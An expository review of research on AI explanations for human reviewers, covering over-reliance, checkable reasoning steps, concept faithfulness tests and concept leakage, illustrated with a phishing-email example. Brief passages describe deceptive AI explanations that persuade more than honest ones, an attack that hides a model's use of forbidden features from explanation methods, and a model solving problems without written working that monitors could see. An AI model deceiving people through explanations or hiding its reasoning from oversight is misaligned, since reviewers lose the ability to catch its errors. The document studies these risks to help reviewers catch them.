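Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. Sensitivity (*d*′) was about 0.54 with two-sided arguments and 0.57 with the full reasoning, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. With only about 100 judgements behind each percentage, the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers could also be due to chance. The study does support the conclusion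 that people were poor at this task with every format, since they always accepted about half of the wrong answers.

Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0 percent of the time, even though a different model had written it after the AI had answered. They rated the full reasoning as helpful only 56.5 percent of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they judged 86.7 percent of the answers correct. Their judgments of the answers were right 55.8 percent of the time when they found the full reasoning helpful, compared with 66.7 percent when they found it unhelpful.

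Several other experiments found that written explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to rely more on an AI's predictions but didn't make people more accurate, because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In an earlier experiment with 1,192 people, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), deliberately false explanations persuaded people more than either false labels alone or honest explanations did.

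How often an explanation misleads people can also depend on their experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their first choice for a wrong AI suggestion. After reading a text explanation, people without AI experience did so 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than text did (59.0 percent). A fraud team that tests explanations only on its engineers could therefore choose the format that works worst for reviewers without AI experience.

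How developers request an explanation may add to the problem. In their experiment, Irons and colleagues prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even for wrong answers, and the resulting justifications misled participants. Participants over-relied on the justifications even though the researchers kept some in which the model instead explained why the answer was wrong. The fake-review study also used a prompt telling ChatGPT to be convincing.

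### What makes a step checkable

A reviewer can check a step of reasoning most easily if it is short, makes sense on its own and points to its source. "The message shows classic signs of phishing" is short, but it points to nothing. The argument about the mailbox notice could look like this instead:

| Step | Source | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The sender claims to be the IT service desk. | Signature | Find it in the email |
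| 2. The email asks for a password. | Second sentence | Find it in the email |
| 3. The service desk never asks for passwords. | Company security policy | Look it up |
| 4. The request does not fit the claimed sender. | Steps 1, 2 and 3 | Decide whether it follows |

If the policy allows such requests, step 4 fails, and the reviewer knows exactly why. The same false premise would be easier to miss in continuous prose.

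The distinction between the first three steps and the last comes from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), a protocol for checking reasoning. Annotators first decide whether a step is relevant to the answer. They then label it as a statement of fact that needs a source, an inference from earlier steps, or both, and check it accordingly. Automatic checkers had particular trouble with the inferences. *SAFE* (2026) instructs a language model to make this distinction as it writes, performing one action per step and ending each step with a label such as "Attribution" or "Logical". An evaluator then checks the step against the retrieved passages.

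When steps cite their premises, software can also check some of the inferences. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes a method that translates each step into formal logic and tests whether its conclusion follows from the steps it cites. Of the 39 failures the researchers examined by hand, 21 came from people's faulty reasoning, 11 from bad translations into logic, and 7 from mistakes in the dataset's annotations. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at the step again, but it doesn't prove that the step is wrong.

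Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a better layout helps people find bad steps. The 125 students in their analysis checked solutions to school maths problems, such as finding a bathroom floor's area in square feet from the number of six-inch tiles along each side. Each student saw one of four formats, three of which were interactive. The interactive formats kept the problem and a summary of its numbers on screen, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons to move through the steps.

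| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent in the first column, more than any of the groups did. Because each student saw only one correct solution, we can also learn little from the study about false alarms. The second column, where the gain was 13 to 19 points, is better evidence because the solutions had four to seven steps and students would rarely find the faulty one by guessing.

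The statistics need some caution because Zhou and colleagues report an identical test result for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time. This is very unlikely to be correct for three different measures, although their separate comparisons with plain text differ. They also introduced the colours, the summary and the buttons together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Arithmetic also suits this kind of presentation unusually well, because a student can recalculate a step with certainty, whereas a reviewer who reaches "the request does not fit the claimed sender" still has to use judgement.

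Laying out the reasoning steps doesn't help people much in noticing that one is missing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a scene described in a picture and text. Some explanations were sound, while others had a planted contradiction, an invented detail or an important step removed. People reported an error in 69.0 percent of the explanations with contradictions and 66.3 percent of those with invented details, but in only 39.4 percent of those with missing steps. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound explanations.

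Gaps were also the most common fault in unaltered explanations from six AI models. Some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. People reported errors in 40.5 percent of explanations with confident phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50.4 percent of those with hedging words such as "might". These figures appear to include sound explanations, so confident wording may have made people less inclined to report any error, real or not.

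AI models also tended to miss gaps when Park and colleagues asked them to check the explanations. They found 31 percent of the gaps when asked a general question about errors, and 79 percent when the prompt described the possible types of error, without raising more false alarms. A prompt aimed specifically at gaps raised this to 90 percent, but the models then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations. Asking human reviewers what an explanation leaves out, such as the deadline in the mileage email, might also help them, though Park and colleagues did not try it.

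## Testing whether a semantic explanation describes what the model used

A classifier computes with unnamed numbers, so a semantic explanation requires a person or a program to decide that some pattern in them represents a concept such as "time pressure". Word highlights don't need this step because the words are already in the email. Both kinds of explanation can give a wrong score, but a concept can also have the wrong name, and reviewers seldom see how its score or name was determined.

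Suppose an ordinary classifier gives the mailbox notice a 94 percent probability of fraud, and a separate program lists "time pressure" as the reason. The mailbox closes at 6 pm today, so the concept is present, and it is a sensible reason to suspect fraud. To find out whether the classifier used it, someone edits the email and runs the classifier again (the figures are invented):

| Version of the email | Probability of fraud |
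|---|---|
| Original | 94% |
| Without the deadline | 93% |
| Without "IT Service Desk" | 35% |

The deadline had little effect on the classifier's output. The classifier relied on the signature, perhaps because many fraudulent emails in its training data had the same one. A reviewer who believes the stated reason will judge this email correctly but won't expect the classifier to make a mistake when the real service desk emails staff. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) points out that a concept can describe a text well without influencing the model's output.

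Writing an explanation in sentences adds a step that can introduce errors. GPT-3.5, for example, misreported word scores when describing them. Even the reasoning that a language model writes out may omit much of its work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for earlier models.

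### Removing a concept

Researchers can run the same test inside a network by switching off a concept instead of editing the text. Ranjbar and colleagues built classifiers for emotions, news topics and toxic comments. Each classifier's label depends only on a set of concept scores. The network learns these concepts instead of using a preset list, and language models name them afterwards.

For toxic comments that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers set the concepts that most supported the label to zero. The predicted probability of toxicity fell by an average of 34.7 percentage points. Setting the same number of random concepts to zero lowered it by only 0.3 points, so the classifier did rely on the concepts identified as supporting the label.

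A drop in the label's probability when concepts are removed doesn't show that those concepts mean anything to a person. On the emotion task, removing the ten most supportive concepts lowered the label's probability by 28.3 points. A comparison network trained without any incentive to form distinct concepts relied even more on its top ten, with a drop of 37.1 points, although its concepts overlapped more and would presumably be harder to name.

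Kumar and Ahuja (2026) point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that setting a concept to zero in a removal test may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. It can also give the network an input unlike anything in its training data, so the output means little. Editing the email has similar drawbacks.

Many word highlights, including LIME's, also depend on removing words. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploits this by changing a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations would hide its reliance on features it shouldn't have used.

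### Checking the names

A concept that the model uses can still have a misleading name. Ranjbar and colleagues had two language models propose names for each concept from the phrases and examples that activated it, with a third model as referee. They then ran three automated audits of 300 concepts, 100 from each task. The auditor was given each name with its evidence and scored how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was, and how specific the name was.

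At least two of the three audits accepted 65 percent of the names under strict criteria and 71.3 percent under looser ones. For toxicity, the strict figure was 62 percent. If bad names occur independently, a display with three toxicity concepts would have three good names only about a quarter of the time:

0.62³ ≈ 0.24

Some of the rejected names were too narrow, such as "Oil" for a concept that also responded to power shortages and an airport collapse. Others were wrong, such as "Politics" for a concept whose evidence was mainly sports and injury terms, including "knee" and "Manchester United". A toxicity concept whose name included "Negative Moral Character" responded to several messages of thanks.

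No people took part in the audit, and the automated audits' results agreed least on toxicity. The audits also tested each concept's name against only that concept's strongest evidence, so a name could pass and still not fit a borderline comment.

However, a good concept name can expose a mistake. The toxicity classifier gave "What a load of rubbish!" a 93 percent probability of being toxic, although the dataset marks it as harmless. The concepts behind the prediction had names about negative or dismissive language, so a moderator who saw those names could tell that the classifier had treated dismissive language as toxic.

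### Pairs of texts with one concept changed

Toker and colleagues avoid crude deletions by having a language model write a complete second version of each text. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, had people edit restaurant reviews for this purpose, but the reviews were short and covered only four concepts. *LIBERTy* uses texts of 300 to 350 words: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts describing medical symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. The procedure has four steps:

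1. The researchers specify the concepts and how they influence one another. An applicant's gender, for example, affects their education and work experience, which in turn affect how qualified they are.
2. A program draws a value for each concept, and GPT-4o writes a text that fits those values, a given persona and a given outline.
3. The program changes one concept and updates any others that depend on it. GPT-4o writes the text again with the same persona and outline, and with no randomness in its choice of words.
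4. The classifier labels both versions.

The effect of the change is then

effect = *f*(changed text) − *f*(original text)

where *f* gives the classifier's probability for each label.

An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the second text. Its error distance measures how far off the estimates are, and 0 is perfect. Its order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which it correctly ranks two changes by their effect on a label. If removing time pressure lowers the probability of fraud by 30 points and removing an attachment request lowers it by 10, a method that ranks the attachment request higher gets that comparison wrong.

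| How the method estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a similar text with the other concept value, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Finds a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Finds a similar text, using a general measure of similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Has a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erases the concept from the network's activations (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

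Guessing would give an order-faithfulness of roughly 0.5, so the bottom two methods were no better than guessing. The best method got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. It was much more accurate for DeBERTa, a small language model trained on the same task (0.88), than for GPT-4o (0.70).

Rewriting by a language model had been the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because CEBaB's correct answers came from human edits, which language models imitate easily.

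When the program in *LIBERTy* changes an applicant's gender, their education may change too, so a classifier that uses only education would seem to react to gender. Such an edit is useful for finding out whether a hiring system treats groups differently, but a reviewer checking whether the classifier used a particular phrase needs a narrower one.

The benchmark also tested rankings of the concepts that matter most to a model overall. For GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants, the three most influential were work experience, education and race. The best method replaced race with age, and the rewriting method replaced it with socioeconomic background. Someone using either ranking to check for racial bias could have missed it. In the examples that Toker and colleagues analysed, every method left out at least one of the top three concepts, although the best one found all three for DeBERTa on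 symptom posts.

The same concept can also affect models by very different amounts. Changing a nurse's gender shifted the label probabilities by a total of 1.31 for a version of Qwen-2.5 trained on the interviews, but by only 0.23 for Llama-3.1, which wasn't trained on them. An explanation that only lists the concepts in a text would be the same for both models.

Applicants' race, gender and age had weak effects on GPT-4o, and Toker and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it to ignore these traits. But in the nurse interviews, race affected GPT-4o more (0.72) than it affected the true risk of violence in the simulated data (0.48).

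### Reproducing the model's output

If a few concepts really account for a prediction, it should be possible to calculate the prediction from them. Kumar and Ahuja test this for concepts discovered in a network's final layer. They multiply the strength of each concept, *c*, by its stated importance, *α*, and add up the results to get a score for each label *i*:

score*ᵢ* = Σ*ₖ* *αᵢₖ* × *cᵢₖ*

After converting the scores into probabilities, they compare these with the network's own:

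gap = ½ × Σ*ᵢ* |*pᵢ* − *p̂ᵢ*|

The gap is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Suppose a classifier gives an email a 95 percent probability of fraud, but the concepts add up to 60 percent. The label is the same, but the gap is ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35, and the concepts don't explain why the classifier was nearly certain.

Kumar and Ahuja require simple addition because the reader must be able to connect the concepts with the output. Earlier tests used more complicated calculations, and two of them failed a basic check. One gave a perfect score even when the researchers replaced the importance values with random numbers, because it never used those values. The other trained a network with about a million adjustable numbers to predict the output from the concepts. In one version, the network matched the classifier's top label 9 percent of the time with a perfect explanation and 98 percent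 of the time with a random one.

They then tested seven ways of discovering concepts on an image classifier. Four of them illustrate the range:

| Method | Same top label as the classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |

CRAFT's concepts had helped people predict a classifier's output on huskies and wolves, but in this test they reproduced the model's probabilities very badly. This is partly because CRAFT finds each class's concepts using only images of that class, so they carry little information about the other classes' scores. That might matter less with just two labels, as in fraud detection. The test also used only five concepts per class, while CRAFT's developers used 25, but adding more made little difference.

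A small gap still doesn't prove that the concepts have the right names, because the calculation would give the same result if someone swapped the names "time pressure" and "attachment".

### Simpler explanations fit less well

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, report a trade-off between how easy an explanation is to understand and how faithful it is. They explained a network that recognises scenes in photos, using 16 concepts such as "bed". The concepts could be simple yes-or-no values, probabilities, or numbers without limits. The researchers then measured the average distance between the network's outputs and the outputs calculated from the concepts:

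| Form of the concepts | Indoor or outdoor | 16 scene groups | 20 specific scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 | 4.12 |
| Probability | 6.79 | 2.54 | – |
| Unlimited number | 0.93 | 1.26 | 2.20 |

Unlimited numbers fitted best every time, but they are the hardest to interpret. For example, a reviewer can check whether an email contains time pressure but can't verify that its time pressure is 2.37.

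The trade-off between simplicity and fit was not consistent. Probabilities did worse than yes-or-no values on the indoor-outdoor task. When the researchers fitted explanations only to the network's chosen label, instead of all its scores, unlimited numbers produced the largest distance on that task. The yes-or-no values also came from human annotations rather than the network's own detections. If the network mistook a sofa for a bed, those values couldn't reflect the mistake, so simplicity may not account for all of their poor fit.

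### Whether concept bottleneck models avoid the problem

A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid the trade-off in the step from concepts to label, because the concepts are part of that calculation. In the mileage example, the weights add up to the fraud score. Kumar and Ahuja write that combining the explanation and the model removes the need for faithfulness checks. Their argument is convincing for this step, but it doesn't cover the step from the email to the concepts. Concept leakage can also undermine the step from concepts to label, even though that step looks transparent.

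Suppose a fraud classifier has one concept, time pressure, and its developers trained the detector and predictor together. For emails with a deadline, the detector has learned to give a score of 0.95 if there is no greeting and 0.75 if there is one. The predictor multiplies the score by 10 and subtracts 8.5:

| Email | Score | Sum | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline, no greeting | 0.95 | 1.0 | 73% |
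| Deadline and greeting | 0.75 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Either email, after a reviewer confirms time pressure | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |

The reviewer sees the same blue box for both emails but gets different labels, because the missing greeting influenced the result through a concept unrelated to greetings. When the reviewer confirms that concept, which was already blue, the second email's label changes from legitimate to fraudulent. Concept leakage passes hidden information to the model's own predictor, whereas label leakage reveals the label to the reader.

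Researchers have several ways to detect this. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the true concepts:

leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the true values of six concepts are enough to label at most 85 percent of emails correctly, and the model labels 92 percent correctly, it must be using other information to gain the extra 7 points. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) applies the same idea to single concepts. A concept leaks if its predicted score carries more information about the label than its true value does.

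*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a shuffling test that breaks the connection between the concepts and their meanings. After the shuffling, a model that relies on those meanings should do no better than guessing. One existing design, whose concepts need no human annotation, failed the test because its predictor could still infer the class from the exact concept scores.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage, but only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

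The most thorough check so far concerns the bird photos commonly used to test these models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features that human annotators had recorded for each photo. The best one identified 37.5 percent of the birds correctly, whereas published concept models exceed 70 percent. Each photo's annotations came from one person and contain many mistakes, so 37.5 percent isn't a strict limit. But the gap is too large to attribute the published models' extra accuracy to the named concepts without further checks.

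To find where the extra accuracy came from, researchers tried to predict the species from the displayed concept scores alone. For a design that also keeps a hidden list of numbers for each concept, these predictions were 52.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.5 percent for the model itself. About 15 points of accuracy therefore depended on information that a reviewer would not see. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the gap was only one point, but predictions from its displayed scores were still 57.2 percent accurate, well above the accuracy of predictions from the human annotations.

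Rounding the scores to yes or no would prevent the trick with 0.95 and 0.75. But when Saralajew and colleagues used models trained with the same concept labels for every bird of a species, rounding hardly changed how well the scores revealed the species. Such a model can recognise the species first and then mark all its typical features as present, even ones that aren't visible in the photo.

They also blurred the body part that each concept referred to. In the design with hidden numbers, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, barely more than after blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases. Another model, which scored each concept from a small patch of the photo, often used the head to detect wing and tail features. A fraud detector could similarly learn to report time pressure whenever it recognises a familiar scam,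 whether or not the email sets a deadline.

Some researchers defend leakage because the extra information may keep a model accurate when its list of concepts leaves out something important. Saralajew and colleagues accept that this can be harmless. An organisation might reasonably prefer the more accurate model, but its reviewers can't check the leaked information.

### False cues that nobody suspects

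The tests described so far require someone to name a concept first. The signature in the mailbox notice, for example, would be easy to test, but only once someone had thought of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody has thought of the relevant concept, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their coauthor Been Kim helped develop TCAV.

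The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on one of three false cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The tag, for example, was pasted onto the hand X-rays of all the youngest children. To confirm that a classifier had learned its cue, they added the cue to images that the classifier had placed in other classes. They counted the classifier as relying on the cue if it then moved more than 85 percent of those images to the class associated with the cue.

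When the researchers knew which cue to look for, highlighted pixels and TCAV both revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Someone who doesn't know the cue might examine only images that lack it, and on those images the explanations didn't reliably distinguish a faulty classifier from a sound one. Highlights also sometimes made a sound classifier appear to rely on a cue it had ignored.

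Two hundred people then judged whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to use. They saw highlights, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the predictions. The researchers told half of the groups about possible false cues. TCAV scores helped these groups, but only when the cues were visible. The other explanations didn't help them, and no explanation helped the groups that hadn't been told.

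This is limited evidence for concepts, because TCAV needs someone to supply the right concept and the participants were judging a whole classifier rather than a single prediction. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, using a different measure to argue that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. A reviewer would still have to notice the cue and recognise it as false.

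Adebayo and colleagues cite text experiments in which the success of highlights depended on the task and the type of cue. Highlights should suit a signature like "IT Service Desk" fairly well, since a reviewer could see it highlighted without having listed it as a concept. Highlights can't show a missing greeting because there is no word to colour, and a concept list reveals it only if the list includes greetings. Once a fraud team suspects either cue, it can test the classifier directly by adding the signature to harmless emails, or deleting their greetings, and counting how many labels change to fraudulent.
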